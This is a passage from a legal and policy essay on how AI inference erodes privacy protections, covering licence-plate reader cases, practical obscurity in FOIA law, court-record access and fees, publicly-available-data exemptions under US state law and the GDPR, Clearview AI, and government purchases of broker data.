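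Rulings about small camera networks become authority for larger ones, even when judges limit those rulings to their facts. In *United States v. Martin* (2024), a case from Richmond, Virginia, the police had three snapshots of the defendant's car and the city had 66 cameras. The judge expressly limited the ruling to those facts. Davis acknowledged this but still drew on *Martin* in his ruling on a city with 176 cameras, which he limited in the same way. Courts normally decide cases on the facts in front of them, and a judge who guessed at future technology could easily get it wrong. But if each new network is only somewhat denser than the last one a court approved, no judge may ever rule on the step that turns the cameras into a dragnet.

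An appeals court could adopt a clearer test. The Eleventh Circuit, whose decisions bind federal judges in Alabama, heard argument on plate readers on 29 July 2026 but had not ruled by mid-September. In an *Opinion and Order*, a judge of the US District Court for the Northern District of Ohio who had to rule on the same question called it "close and difficult".

### Searching for a description instead of a plate

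Every police query in these cases concerned a particular car. Video analytics software, which recognises objects, people and events in footage, also lets officers start from a description. Some tools accept ordinary language, so an officer can type "white van with a ladder and a dented door" even if nobody has labelled the images. A model compares an embedding of the officer's words with embeddings of the images and returns the closest matches.

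Without such software, most of what the cameras record would be of little use to police who didn't have a plate number. If each of Norfolk's 176 cameras photographed 5,000 vehicles a day, an invented figure, they would take about 18.5 million pictures in 21 days. A person who spent two seconds on each would need more than 10,000 hours, which would cost about $500,000 at $50 an hour. A model can search them in seconds. The photographs show things that were in public view, but until recently nobody could have looked at them all.

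Analytics can also let a network track cars more closely without new cameras. The expert who counted matches for Norfolk left out about half of the database entries because they showed fewer than four legible plate characters. Flock advertises that its software can match such cars by other features. If it did so reliably, each driver would have more recorded sightings, with shorter gaps between them. Davis assumed the official count was somewhat low but saw no evidence that it was low enough to matter.

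Flock has also advertised that its data can help identify "patterns of movement and association between vehicles". Two cars that repeatedly pass the same cameras within seconds of each other probably belong to people who know each other or work the same shift, but neither driver has exposed that relationship to any one passer-by.

Under the older cases, none of this is a search. Officers may examine what is in public view, the Supreme Court accepted in *Kyllo* that an inference alone is not a search, and the judges in *Tuggle* upheld 18 months of filming outside a man's home. A defence lawyer has a better argument if the police had no suspect. A query for every white van with a ladder resembles the request to Google in *Chatrie*, which began with a place and a time and produced a list of people to investigate. If 200 vans fit the description and only one was involved in the crime, the police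 also see the movements of 199 innocent drivers.

Courts have barely addressed this so far, but a federal lawsuit from April 2026 may force them to. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Tan v. City of San Jose* summarises the complaint, in which three residents object to the photographs taken by 474 cameras and to the city's use of AI to analyse them.

### The case for leaving the cameras alone

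The police have a reasonable case for treating plate readers differently from phones. The cameras don't track anyone indoors or down a side street, and state law requires drivers to display a plate so that others can read it. Flock Safety's *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* stresses that in *Carpenter* the Supreme Court said it was not questioning conventional camera-based tools. Davis added that a fixed watchtower or checkpoint would have been familiar when the Fourth Amendment was adopted, unlike a device that records someone's every step.

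Norfolk's police have also used the cameras to find stolen cars, missing people and vehicles that left the scene of violent crimes. These successes do not show how many of the cases the police would have solved without the cameras, or how many they would have failed to solve if they had needed a warrant. Hill's ruling concerned an officer who looked through a month of someone's past movements. A court could require a warrant for that and still allow an instant alert when a stolen car passes a camera.

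Perhaps the best argument is that elected bodies can set limits, and have been doing so. A Virginia law in force since July 2025 lets police use plate reader data only when they reasonably suspect that a crime has been committed, are looking for a missing or endangered person, or have an alert for a listed vehicle. It also requires audits and limits how long police can keep the data. Alaniz suspected no crime when he looked up Kyle's plate, so this law would have forbidden his query in Virginia. Davis treated the statute as some indication of what the public considers reasonable, but not as settling the constitutional question. Local voters have influence too. In 2026, nine California cities had cancelled their Flock contracts by August, according to the radio station KALW (2026).

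But statutes depend on someone to enforce them. In July 2026 a California appeals court held that drivers can sue under the state's plate reader law only if a violation harmed them (McGuireWoods, *California court rules automated license plate recognition law requires actual harm*, 2026). If an officer looks up a driver's movements out of curiosity, the driver will usually not know, and may have trouble proving harm even after finding out. San Jose's police chief revealed in September that the department had fired an officer for allegedly sharing location data with his cousin.

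A state's limits also apply only within its borders, but the plate reader networks cover many states. In May 2025, Texas authorities looking for a woman who they said had given herself an abortion searched 83,000 cameras across the country, including some in states where abortion is legal. The sheriff said that her family feared she was bleeding to death and that his office wanted to get her to a hospital. Virginia now forbids its police to share plate reader data with agencies in other states, but a national search can still include data on a Virginian who drives into a state without such a law.

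## Practical obscurity: records that are public but hard to find

Arrests, trials and convictions are public events in the United States, and anyone may learn of them. Yet in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989), the Supreme Court recognised a privacy interest in a list of such events because the separate entries were hard to find. The Court was interpreting the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives anyone a right to federal agency records unless one of nine exemptions applies. The decision lets agencies withhold such lists, but it does not stop anyone else from compiling them.

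### Charles Medico's criminal record

A CBS news correspondent and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press asked the FBI for the criminal records of four members of the Medico family. A Pennsylvania commission had reported that organised crime figures dominated the family's company, which had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. The FBI released its records on three of the Medicos after they died. It said it had no record of financial crimes by the fourth, Charles, but would not say whether it had records of any other crimes by him.

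The FBI had such records, known as rap sheets, on more than 24 million people. Each lists a person's arrests, charges, convictions and prison terms, and the FBI normally kept it until the person turned 80. The journalists wanted only the entries that were already matters of public record. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, at first agreed with them that what mattered was whether the information was publicly available at its original source. On rehearing in *Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press v. Department of Justice*, Judge Kenneth Starr changed his mind and dissented, because he now thought a computerised data bank raised different issues from the source records.

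The Supreme Court sided with the FBI, and no justice dissented. In the majority opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Justice Stevens reasoned that people can keep very few facts entirely to themselves, so privacy must include some control over how far a fact spreads. Information can be private if it is "not freely available to the public". He inferred that these entries were not freely available because the federal government had spent money gathering and indexing them, and because the journalists would otherwise have had no reason to ask the FBI for them. He also noted that 47 states restricted access to criminal-history summaries even though the individual events were public.

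Stevens then reasoned that disclosure would not serve FOIA's purpose of showing what the government is doing, because Medico's record would reveal nothing directly about the congressman's behaviour or how the Defense Department awarded contracts. The Court therefore adopted a general rule that agencies may withhold a private citizen's rap sheet from third parties without weighing each case, because the interest in its practical obscurity "will always be high". Justice Blackmun agreed with the result but not the rule, which he thought would fail in a case such as that of a congressional candidate convicted of tax fraud five years earlier.

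The word "always" fits badly with Stevens's reasoning. He based the privacy interest largely on the fact that, in the 1980s, assembling the entries took a diligent search of courthouses and police stations across the country. The interest therefore depends largely on how available the records are, and many records have already become easier to find.

### What makes information obscure

A record is obscure when anyone may see it but hardly anyone will take the trouble to find it. A 1985 conviction in a county's paper files is obscure, even though it bears the person's name. Obscurity differs from secrecy and anonymity. A sealed indictment is secret because the court lets almost nobody read it. A complaint filed by "Jane Doe" is anonymous because it does not name her, though anyone can read it.

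Hartzog and Selinger (2015), in *Surveillance as Loss of Obscurity*, define obscurity as the idea that information is safe to some degree when it is hard to obtain or understand. Like Surden, they rely on effort to deter most people, and they accept that a determined enemy may still succeed. They take four factors that make online information easy to discover or understand from earlier work by Hartzog and Frederic Stutzman. Information is obscure if any one of these factors is missing.

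| Factor | Missing when | What a language model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Search visibility | No search engine leads to the information | An agent can read the files themselves, without an index |
| Unprotected access | A password, privacy setting or other barrier keeps readers out | Little, unless someone with access shares the contents |
| Identification | The author or subject has no name or uses a pseudonym | A model can often infer the name from other details |
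| Clarity | The text uses code, jargon or private references | A model can explain much of it |

The table's last column applies their theory to today's models, which did not exist in 2015. These models weaken three of the four factors, so obscurity now depends mainly on restricted access.

Under Europe's "right to be forgotten", people can ask Google to remove certain links about them, while the original page stays online. Hartzog and Selinger use this right as an example and defend it as a way to make old facts harder to find without rewriting history. But an AI agent that goes directly to a newspaper's archive can find the page without the link.

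### When anyone can compile the record

If an AI agent can assemble a man's criminal record from court websites in seconds, one could argue that he no longer has a privacy interest in the FBI's copy, because nothing in it is obscure. One could also argue that his interest has grown, because an employer or landlord is now far more likely to use whatever the FBI releases. Appeals courts have given some support to each view.

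The D.C. Circuit's *Cell phone FOIA opinion* (2011) supports the first. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) wanted the case names and docket numbers of 255 prosecutions in which the government had obtained phone location data without showing probable cause. All the defendants had been convicted or pleaded guilty. The judges ordered disclosure because they found that these convictions were not practically obscure. Anyone could look up a federal defendant from home on PACER, the federal courts' online records system, or find the conviction with a Google search. The Justice Department had also named many of the defendants in press releases. The judges stressed, too, that each docket number would probably reveal only one recent conviction, whereas a rap sheet covers a lifetime.

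Five years later, in *Detroit Free Press v. Dep't of Justice* (2016), the Sixth Circuit reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the internet. The newspaper had asked for the booking photos, taken after arrest, of four Michigan police officers charged with bribery and drug conspiracy. The court had held in 1996 that defendants who had already appeared in open court had no privacy interest in such photos, but it now overruled that decision nine to seven. The majority wrote that in 1996 a photo appeared in the newspaper or on television and then effectively disappeared, but now "an idle internet search" turns it up. Websites collect decades-old booking photos, and some people pay to have theirs removed. The court told judges to weigh privacy against the public interest in each case, so photos can still be disclosed.

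Judge Boggs, dissenting, thought that easy searching weakened the claim to privacy, because a photo of someone's arrest is hardly private if a stranger can already find the indictment and arrest online. He also warned that the majority's reasoning could extend to any court filing or public statement that turns up in a search.

The disagreement narrows if the question is how much a particular release would add to what people can already find. The invented figures below give the chance that a future landlord learns of the information.

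| Record | If the agency withholds it | If the agency releases it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rap sheet, when court files are on paper | 2% | 60% | 58 points |
| Rap sheet, when agents can read most court files | 55% | 60% | 5 points |
| New booking photo, before the internet | 0% | 3% | 3 points |
| New booking photo, today | 0% | 50% | 50 points |

When searching is easy, an agency does less harm by releasing what people can already find, and more by releasing something for the first time. On that view both courts could be right, since the convictions were already online and the officers' booking photos presumably were not. A New York trial court's decision in *Bursac v. Suozzi* (2008) fits too. Drink-driving arrests were public records, but Nassau County's executive made them easy to find by posting the names and photos of those arrested on an online "Wall of Shame", and the judge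 held that this went too far.

In the second row, the man's chance of being found out has risen from 2% to 55% even if the FBI releases nothing, yet his legal claim has become weaker. This is a problem with the approach, because if courts look only at what the next release adds, each new database makes the one after it easier to justify.

The general rule in *Reporters Committee* avoids that problem for rap sheets, because it lets the FBI keep refusing requests however easy the entries become to find. A rap sheet may still contain things an AI agent cannot get, such as arrests that never led to a public case. An AI agent that matches court files by name will also sometimes attribute a conviction to the wrong person. Even the FBI sometimes mixed up people with similar names in its records.

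Ease of access does not decide every case. Justia's *ACLU, et al. v. Department of Justice* (2014) summarises a later ruling in the phone-tracking dispute. The court let the Department withhold docket details for defendants who had been acquitted or whose charges had been dismissed. Filings after an indictment are generally public whatever the verdict, so ease of access cannot explain why this ruling differed from the earlier one. The judges relied on people's substantial interest in controlling information about charges that never led to a conviction, an interest that does not shrink as software improves.

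FOIA law also treats inference differently from the Fourth Amendment cases. A docket number reveals almost nothing by itself, but the D.C. Circuit counted what people could look up with it when weighing the harm to privacy. As models get better at inferring facts from harmless-looking records, agencies will have grounds to withhold more of them. That protects the people in the records, but it also gives agencies a better excuse to withhold records for their own reasons.

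### Online court records

Federal court files show how different kinds of protection hold up against machine reading. The courts use several, and they depend on different factors.

The federal rules generally require people who file court documents to cut social security and account numbers to the last four digits, give only the year of a birth date, and replace a child's name with initials. Court clerks do not have to check these redactions. A model can scan millions of filings for numbers that lawyers forgot to remove, though a court could run the same scan before publishing the filings. Redaction protects much less against inference, as with the Anthropic interviews, because a filing still needs to describe the job, the injury or the dates in dispute.

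Pseudonyms have the same weakness. Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* reports that a California federal judge let women keep their names out of their suit against xAI over sexual deepfakes made of them with its Grok model. The judge found their fears of harm and retaliation reasonable. Under the order, xAI cannot force them to reveal their names, but a stranger could still try to identify them by comparing the facts in the complaint with what they have posted elsewhere. *Open Justice, Informational Privacy And Judicial Anonymisation* (Prashanth and Mohan, 2026) covers this problem, known as jigsaw identification, in India, where courts are also deciding when to anonymise judgments.

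In social security and immigration cases, the federal rules deliberately preserve some of the old inconvenience of getting court records. Anyone can read the full file at the courthouse, but people outside the case can see only the docket and the court's decisions online. Because the rules restrict access, they are effective against AI agents, at least until someone copies the file and posts it.

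Fees restrict access to everything else. PACER charges 10 cents a page, rising to 12 cents on 1 January 2027. At the new rate, a million pages will cost $120,000. If a person takes a minute to read each page and earns $50 an hour, reading costs another $833,000, so the fee is about an eighth of the total. If a model reads a page for a tenth of a cent (an invented price), reading costs $1,000, and the fee is 99% of the total. The labour of reading used to protect these files far more than the fee did, but now the fee provides nearly all the protection, and only for documents that nobody has already copied. Free Law Project's *FLP Insider* (2026), a newsletter from a nonprofit that campaigns for open court records, describes "massive archives" of legal records and software that collects data from courts across the country.

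A Senate bill would remove this barrier as well. It would replace PACER with a free system and give every filing not under seal a "permanent, predictable URL", according to the court reform group Fix the Court (2026). Predictable addresses would let a program retrieve files in bulk without searching for them.

The public can't read a sealed document, but people can infer what it says from the rest of the record. For example, a judge might seal one defendant's plea agreement in a drugs case, while the docket still shows a sealed filing, three postponed sentencing hearings and a much shorter sentence than the other defendants received. An experienced lawyer would guess that this defendant had helped the police. A model could look for the same signs in the case of every defendant in the district, and a wrong guess could be as dangerous for the defendant as a right one.

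Judges can extend restrictions on access to cover AI. In *Airbnb v. Tillman*, decided on 2 December 2026, a Kansas magistrate judge considered a protective order, which limits what the parties may do with each other's confidential documents. Alan Tillman, who was representing himself, had let an AI agent read Airbnb's files in a folder on his computer. He argued that he had not uploaded anything because the files stayed on his own drive. Robinson (2026) reports in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* that the judge still found a violation, because Tillman had not first certified the safeguards the order required for AI tools. Such an order binds the parties to a case but not strangers who read public files.

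Expungement is the most exposed of the legal protections that depend on records being hard to find. Its terms vary by state, but typically a court orders officials to erase or seal the record of an arrest or conviction so that the person can start again. The order usually does not cover copies that private archives made earlier, which mattered little when those copies were hard to search. Now someone with copies of a court database from before and after the order can compare them and list the people whose cases have disappeared, so removing a record can make it easier to single out.

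### Who can afford to look

Open-records advocates object that obscurity never protected people equally. A bank or a large newspaper could always send someone to the courthouse, but a tenant who wanted to check a landlord's history of evictions often could not. In *PACER Fees Are Going Up 20%. They Should Be Going Away*, Reitman (2026) calls PACER an expensive and outdated barrier between the public and its own court records. A federal appeals court warned in 2020 that if many people cannot afford the fees, the public will be less able to act as a check on the courts (quoted in Above the Law's *Appeals Court Confirms What You Already Knew*, 2020).

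The judiciary answers that most individual users pay nothing. U.S. Courts' *PACER Fee Increase Effective January 1, 2027* (2026) says the courts will waive fees for anyone who incurs $40 or less in a quarter, up from $30, and that the fee increase will pay for modernisation and better security. Reason's *Federal courts are running a surplus charging for public records* (2026) reports that PACER already brings in about $145 million a year and costs a fraction of that to run.

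The waiver helps people with small requests, but it does little to protect privacy. At 12 cents a page, the $40 waiver covers 333 pages, enough to look into a neighbour, a former partner or a job applicant. A researcher who wants to know whether judges treat poor defendants more harshly might need 10,000 cases, which would cost $60,000 at 50 pages each. The fee therefore deters research into how the courts work far more than it deters the prying that practical obscurity once made difficult. A company that sells background checks can pay the fee and spread the cost over its customers.

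Making all the records free would help the researcher, but it would also let anyone's agent read every defendant's file. Courts could instead drop the fees but, following the rule for immigration and social security cases, keep the most sensitive kinds of file off the internet and let people read them at the courthouse. A tenant or a reporter could then see any one of those files by going there, but nobody could easily collect them all.

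## Exemptions for information that is published or for sale

Most American privacy statutes give people rights over personal information but exclude "publicly available" information from that term, so they put few limits on what a company does with a court file copied from a public website. European law protects public data too, and relaxes only one restriction for sensitive facts that people have published about themselves. Both approaches are simple to apply to a fact that someone has posted, but harder to apply to one that nobody posted and that a model can infer from what people did post.

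### What counts as public

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) lets residents find out what information a business holds about them, correct it, have some of it deleted and stop the business from selling it. Mahoney (2026), in *Legislative Update and Authorization of Agency Positions on Pending Legislation*, a memo to the board of the state's privacy agency, explains that these rights do not cover government records, or anything a business has "a reasonable basis to believe" the person or the media lawfully made public. They also do not cover information from someone the person had told, unless the person "restricted the information to a specific audience".

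That last clause is broad. If a woman tells a colleague that she is pregnant without saying who else may know, and the colleague passes it on, a business could argue that her pregnancy is now publicly available information. Mahoney points out that people share information with companies hundreds of times a day and rarely get a real chance to restrict where it goes.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 435* (2025) would have narrowed the exclusion by deleting the clause about information from other people. It would also have required that the person or the media had in fact published the information, regardless of what the business believed. Consumer groups and a teachers' union supported the bill, while advertisers, technology companies and the state Chamber of Commerce opposed it. An Assembly committee held it back on 13 August 2026, so the wider exclusion is still law.

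Virginia's 2021 statute has much the same exclusion as California's. Colorado's statute, also from 2021, excludes government records and information that a business reasonably believes the consumer has made public, but does not mention information that came from other people.

There are good reasons for some exclusion. Without one, a politician could demand that a company delete the record of his property deals, and a search engine might need permission to index anyone's name. American legislators also have to respect the First Amendment, which strongly protects publishing true information.

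The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no such exclusion. A company that collects public posts about identifiable people needs a legal ground and generally has to tell them. Article 9 also bans the use of data revealing matters such as health, religion or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. One exception, Article 9(2)(e), covers data "manifestly made public by the data subject", meaning the person the data is about. Publication by a friend or a newspaper does not count. Even when the exception applies, the company's other duties remain.

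### An illness nobody mentioned

Suppose a woman posts publicly under her own name. She writes that she never goes running without a packet of sweets, complains that the sensor on her arm woke her at 3 a.m., and asks which airports let people walk round the body scanner. She never mentions an illness. A data broker, a company that collects and sells information about people it has no dealings with, runs a model over her posts. The model concludes that she probably has type 1 diabetes, and the broker adds this to her profile and offers it for sale. (The case is invented.)

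| Law | Her posts | The inferred diabetes | Whether the broker needs her consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Exempt | Probably covered, as sensitive data | No, but she can object afterwards |
| Virginia | Exempt | Probably covered, perhaps not as sensitive data | Only if the inference counts as sensitive |
| GDPR | Covered | Covered, as sensitive data | Yes, unless another exception applies |

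The CCPA's definition of personal information includes inferences that a business draws from listed kinds of data "to create a profile about a consumer". It does not specify whether inferences from public data are exempt. *Opinion No. 20-303* (Bonta and Lee, 2022), issued by California's attorney general, concluded that a business must disclose such an inference on request even if it need not disclose the public information behind it. The listed data includes property records, which are often public, and Bonta and Lee found that the list does not distinguish between public and private sources.

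Courts need not follow an attorney general's opinion. In 2022 the exclusion covered only government records, and a wider version that also covers social media posts took effect in 2023. Bonta and Lee wrote that the coming amendments changed none of their conclusions, but did not discuss social media posts.

The broker could therefore argue that the woman's illness was public because anyone could have inferred it. This argument is weak, because she published only the clues. If a court accepted it, inferences would be exempt when they were easy to draw, and better models would make more of them easy. Oddly, a true label would also lose its protection as personal information while a false one kept it, because nobody can publish an illness she does not have.

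Even on the attorney general's reading, the woman's rights only help her after she has been labeled. She can ask to see the label, stop its sale and limit its use. She can also send a single deletion request to every data broker through a state website, which brokers must check at least every 45 days. But the broker may keep her posts, and a model can derive the label from them again in seconds. The new label would also be personal information, but she might never find out about it.

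Cheap inference also lets the broker avoid holding the label. When inference was expensive, companies had reason to do it once and store the result, and the CCPA gives people rights over stored results. Now the broker can sell the exempt posts and leave the customer to run the model. A large business customer would then hold personal information of its own, but a small landlord probably falls below the CCPA's size thresholds, and the law doesn't cover government agencies. However, the CCPA lists AI systems "capable of outputting personal information" as a form personal information can take. That might cover a model trained on her posts, but it less obviously covers a general model that first processes them when a customer asks.

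In Virginia, a business needs consent to use data revealing a "mental or physical health diagnosis". The broker could argue that a model's guess is not a diagnosis.

### Europe's rule on deduction

In 2022 the EU's highest court held that publishing data from which a reader could deduce someone's sexual orientation counts as processing sensitive data. The case came from Lithuania, which required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published most of each declaration online. The director of an environmental organisation had not filed one and challenged the commission's decision against him. A declaration would name his spouse or partner, and a reader could deduce his sexual orientation from that name, although a name is not sensitive in itself. The judges reasoned that a narrower reading of the GDPR would defeat its purpose of protecting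 people against especially serious intrusions.

On this reasoning, the woman's posts are health data when a broker uses them to find out about her health. The broker's best defence is Article 9(2)(e), because she made the posts public. But she published only remarks about sweets and alarms, and the diagnosis is new data. The same court interpreted the exemption narrowly in 2024, in a case that the privacy campaigner Max Schrems brought against Meta. Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public event. The judges held that this did not entitle Meta to use other data about his orientation, gathered elsewhere, to personalise adverts. If an open statement about a subject does not allow a company to use other data on that subject, remarks about sweets are unlikely to allow a broker to use a diagnosis inferred from them.

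The European ban therefore covers more data as inference improves, whereas California's exclusion still allows a model to be used on the same posts. If data is sensitive whenever somebody could deduce a sensitive fact from it, a good enough model makes nearly all data about people sensitive. A surname can suggest ethnicity, a photograph of a meal can suggest religion, and a shopping list can suggest pregnancy. Shops and websites could not realistically get explicit consent for all of this data, and regulators would have to choose whom to pursue. The Lithuanian case involved a single, almost certain deduction from a partner's name, so it did not settle how the rule applies to a weak guess that nobody has tried to make.

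Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package* describes a leaked European Commission draft that would have limited the ban to data that "directly reveals" a sensitive trait. The ban would still have covered a statement such as "I am Muslim", but not a pattern of visits to a health clinic. The broker could then have sold the diabetes label without relying on any exception to Article 9.

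The Commission dropped this change before publishing its proposal in November 2025, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws*. Newman (2025) reported in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments* that the head of the EU's board of data protection authorities was "quite relieved". The published version would still add an exception for developing and operating AI systems, subject to safeguards. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reported in June that negotiators had a provisional deal on the package's separate AI rules, and that its two parts had "diverged sharply".

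### Clearview AI and public photographs

Clearview AI sells a search engine for faces. It copies photographs from public websites, uses AI to convert each face into a list of numbers describing its geometry, and stores the numbers with links to the original pages. A customer submits a picture of a stranger and receives the other pictures of that person in the database. Hamilton (2026) notes in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*, an opinion for the Seventh Circuit, that the results can reveal a person's name, personal relationships, and political and religious affiliations. Every photograph was already public, but someone with a picture of a stranger could not have found the others by hand.

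In the United States, people's claims against Clearview depend heavily on where they live. An Illinois statute requires companies to get consent before capturing the geometry of someone's face. In a proposed class settlement, Clearview would have given the people in its database the value of a 23% stake in the company. Each Illinois resident would have received ten times as much as people in most other states, and each resident of California, New York or Virginia five times as much.

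The Seventh Circuit threw out the Clearview settlement on 13 July 2026 because nobody who belonged only to the one-share group had agreed to the split. The judges accepted that differences in state law might well justify the split. They called the nationwide claim "speculative", noting that Clearview had not hacked or tricked anyone and had only analysed photographs "already posted and publicly available on the internet". Publication still counts heavily against people who have no biometric statute to rely on.

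California excludes "publicly available" information from its definition of personal information, but the exclusion does not cover biometric information that a business collects without the person's knowledge. The face geometry that Clearview extracts from a public photograph can therefore still be personal information. The same principle would help the woman in the diabetes example, but California's legislators have not extended it to facts inferred from text.

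Judges in Britain and Canada have been less willing to treat public photographs as free to use. In October 2025, a UK tribunal held that Clearview's scraping falls within the UK version of the GDPR. It did not decide whether Clearview had broken that law. In ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the British privacy regulator welcomed the ruling as confirming that foreign companies must comply if they monitor UK residents. In February 2026, British Columbia's appeal court also ruled against Clearview. It reasoned that Clearview's argument would make any company that gathers personal information through a global search engine immune from domestic privacy laws, as reported in The Canadian Press' *Clearview AI loses B.C. appeal of findings over facial recognition privacy breaches* (2026).

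An Alberta judge rejected Clearview's claim that pictures on social media are publicly available information under the province's law, but found parts of that law unconstitutional, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI data harvesting not protected speech says California appeals court*. One difficulty was that a consent rule strict enough to stop Clearview could also stop an ordinary search engine, which copies public pages in much the same way. A legislature can avoid this by regulating what a company extracts from a page, as Illinois does, instead of the copying.

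Clearview used to sell to private companies, but since at least its 2022 settlement with the ACLU, it has sold only to federal and state agencies and their contractors.

### When the government is the buyer

Police generally need a warrant to demand someone's phone location records from Google. But many apps pass a phone's location to advertising companies, and brokers collect and resell it. Bang and Gallagher's *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI’s role in mass surveillance* reports that US agencies, including the military, have bought this data. Because the brokers sell it willingly, the agencies need neither a warrant nor a subpoena. A federal statute limits when phone and internet companies can give customer records to the government, but it generally does not cover brokers.

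*Chatrie* leaves open whether these purchases are legal, and both sides can cite its wording. The Supreme Court majority wrote that police intrude on a protected interest when they "demand the information", which suggests that a voluntary sale is different. But it also wrote that the police conducted a search when they "gained access" to the records, and police who buy records also gain access to them.

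The government can argue that it learns only what any company could buy. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Ciraolo*, where the police saw no more than any airline passenger might. But hardly anyone buys a stranger's location history, and if data loses protection once it is for sale, brokers can reduce what the Fourth Amendment protects by selling more. The police could also pay a broker for much the same information that *Chatrie* requires a warrant to get from Google. *From Data to Decisions*, a law review article, argues that acquiring detailed behavioural data should count as a search even if the government gets it through a private company. It would treat the outputs of models the same way, so an agency could not avoid the rule by buying a prediction that someone has diabetes instead of the posts used to make it.

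Courts can rule on the government's data purchases only if someone learns of them. In September 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published its first report on the commercial data that intelligence agencies acquire, including how much sensitive data they buy. Sherman (2026) argues in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?* that Congress should require similar disclosure from federal law enforcement.

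Attempts to ban the purchases have made little progress in Congress. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have required a court order for many of them, but the Senate did not pass it. The House had another opportunity in April 2026, when it voted to renew Section 702, which lets agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. Representative Ilhan Omar objected that the bill had "no meaningful reforms" (Corbett 2026, *42 House Democrats Join GOP in Passing Warrantless Mass Surveillance Bill*). On the day of the *Chatrie* decision, CyberScoop reported that Don Bell, a lawyer at the Constitution Project, thought Congress still needed to outlaw purchases without a warrant.

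States can restrict such purchases by their own agencies, as Montana did in 2025. They can also reduce the data that brokers have available to sell, which was one aim of California's failed bill. Mahoney writes that the bill's sponsor was concerned about brokers marketing sensitive "publicly available" information to immigration agencies.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, concerned what an agency may do with such data after buying it. The Department insisted on being allowed to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Amodei refused to drop two contractual exceptions, for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. On surveillance, he objected to AI assembling profiles from records that the Department can buy without a judge's approval. He did not accuse the Department of breaking the law, and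 he supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence.

Sean Parnell, the Department's spokesman, replied publicly that the Department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, and was asking only for lawful uses. TechRadar's *‘We cannot in good conscience accede to their request’* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline to provide full access.

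These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Parnell ruled out illegal surveillance, while Amodei was worried about surveillance that may be legal. If neither buying the records nor inferring things from them is a search, an agency could profile millions of people without doing anything Parnell had ruled out. *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) quotes Owen Daniels of Georgetown University, who thought it "seems unlikely" that the Pentagon wanted Claude for mass surveillance, given the restrictions in US law. Matthew Guariglia, a surveillance researcher, answered in the same article that people should look at what the government is capable of, because the uses tend to come later.

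Cost would not stop the Department, which spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year, from profiling every adult in the United States. At the $1 to $4 a profile that Lermen and colleagues paid, profiling the roughly 260 million adults would cost between $260 million and about $1 billion. If the price fell fivefold in a year, the total would be between $52 million and $208 million. These estimates leave out the price of the data and the work of checking the results, and many of the profiles would contain errors.

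The Department also had a reasonable argument that elected officials should decide how the military uses its tools because, unlike a supplier, they answer to voters. Amodei himself accepted that military decisions belong to the Department and that it may choose its contractors. A supplier's refusal restricts only that supplier's model. An agency that already holds the data can hire a competitor or run an open-weight model on its own computers, where no company's terms of use forbid the analysis.

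## When data counts as identifiable

A company that runs a model on its own computers may still have to follow data protection law, but only if the data is personal. The GDPR covers information about an identified or identifiable person, not anonymous data. Whether someone is identifiable depends on how feasible it is to identify them, so the law covers more data as inference gets easier. The spread of a technology for identifying people therefore strengthens people's claim to protection under the GDPR, whereas Travis Tuggle lost in court partly because cameras had become common.

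### Means that someone is reasonably likely to use

Recital 26, a passage in the GDPR's preamble, explains how to decide whether a person is identifiable. Courts must consider all the means "reasonably likely to be used" by the data holder or anyone else to identify the person. The factors include the cost, the time required, the available technology and how that technology is developing.

The EU's highest court interpreted an earlier version of this test in *Breyer* (2016). Patrick Breyer, a German politician, objected that federal government websites stored the internet address of each visitor's computer. His internet provider gave him a new address each time he connected, so the government could not identify him from the address alone, but the provider could. The court held that the address was personal data in the government's hands if the government had a legal way to obtain the provider's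 information, for example after a cyberattack. It added that a means of identification is not reasonably likely to be used if the law prohibits it, or if it would take so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification is insignificant.

Cheaper AI makes it easier to re-identify people but doesn't remove a legal ban on doing so. Under this test, a legislature that banned re-identification could therefore take some data outside the GDPR, even if anyone could identify the people in it for a dollar. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up mainly of national privacy regulators, would limit that result. Its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) presumes that people obey the law unless there is evidence to the contrary, such as weak enforcement or earlier breaches. A contractual promise not to identify anyone counts for less than a statute because the parties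 can revise or ignore it.

The draft predicts that AI agents will further cut the time and cost of re-identification, including the work of gathering public information from scattered sources. It also warns against assuming that nobody would try to identify people in the data. Motives change, and identification can happen by accident, as it did when Ko and colleagues' agents answered a business question.

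The EDPB considers a person identified, even without certainty, if a method picks them out of a large dataset with enough confidence for someone to treat them differently. If a method infers everyone's salary but gets only one right, and nobody can tell which, it has not identified anyone. A system that produces mostly false matches may therefore leave data legally anonymous.

### The same data in different hands

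The same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. The leading case, *EDPS v SRB* (2025), began with the collapse of the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, asked former shareholders and creditors for comments on whether they should get compensation. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, meaning that codes replaced the names and the SRB kept the key linking the codes to people.

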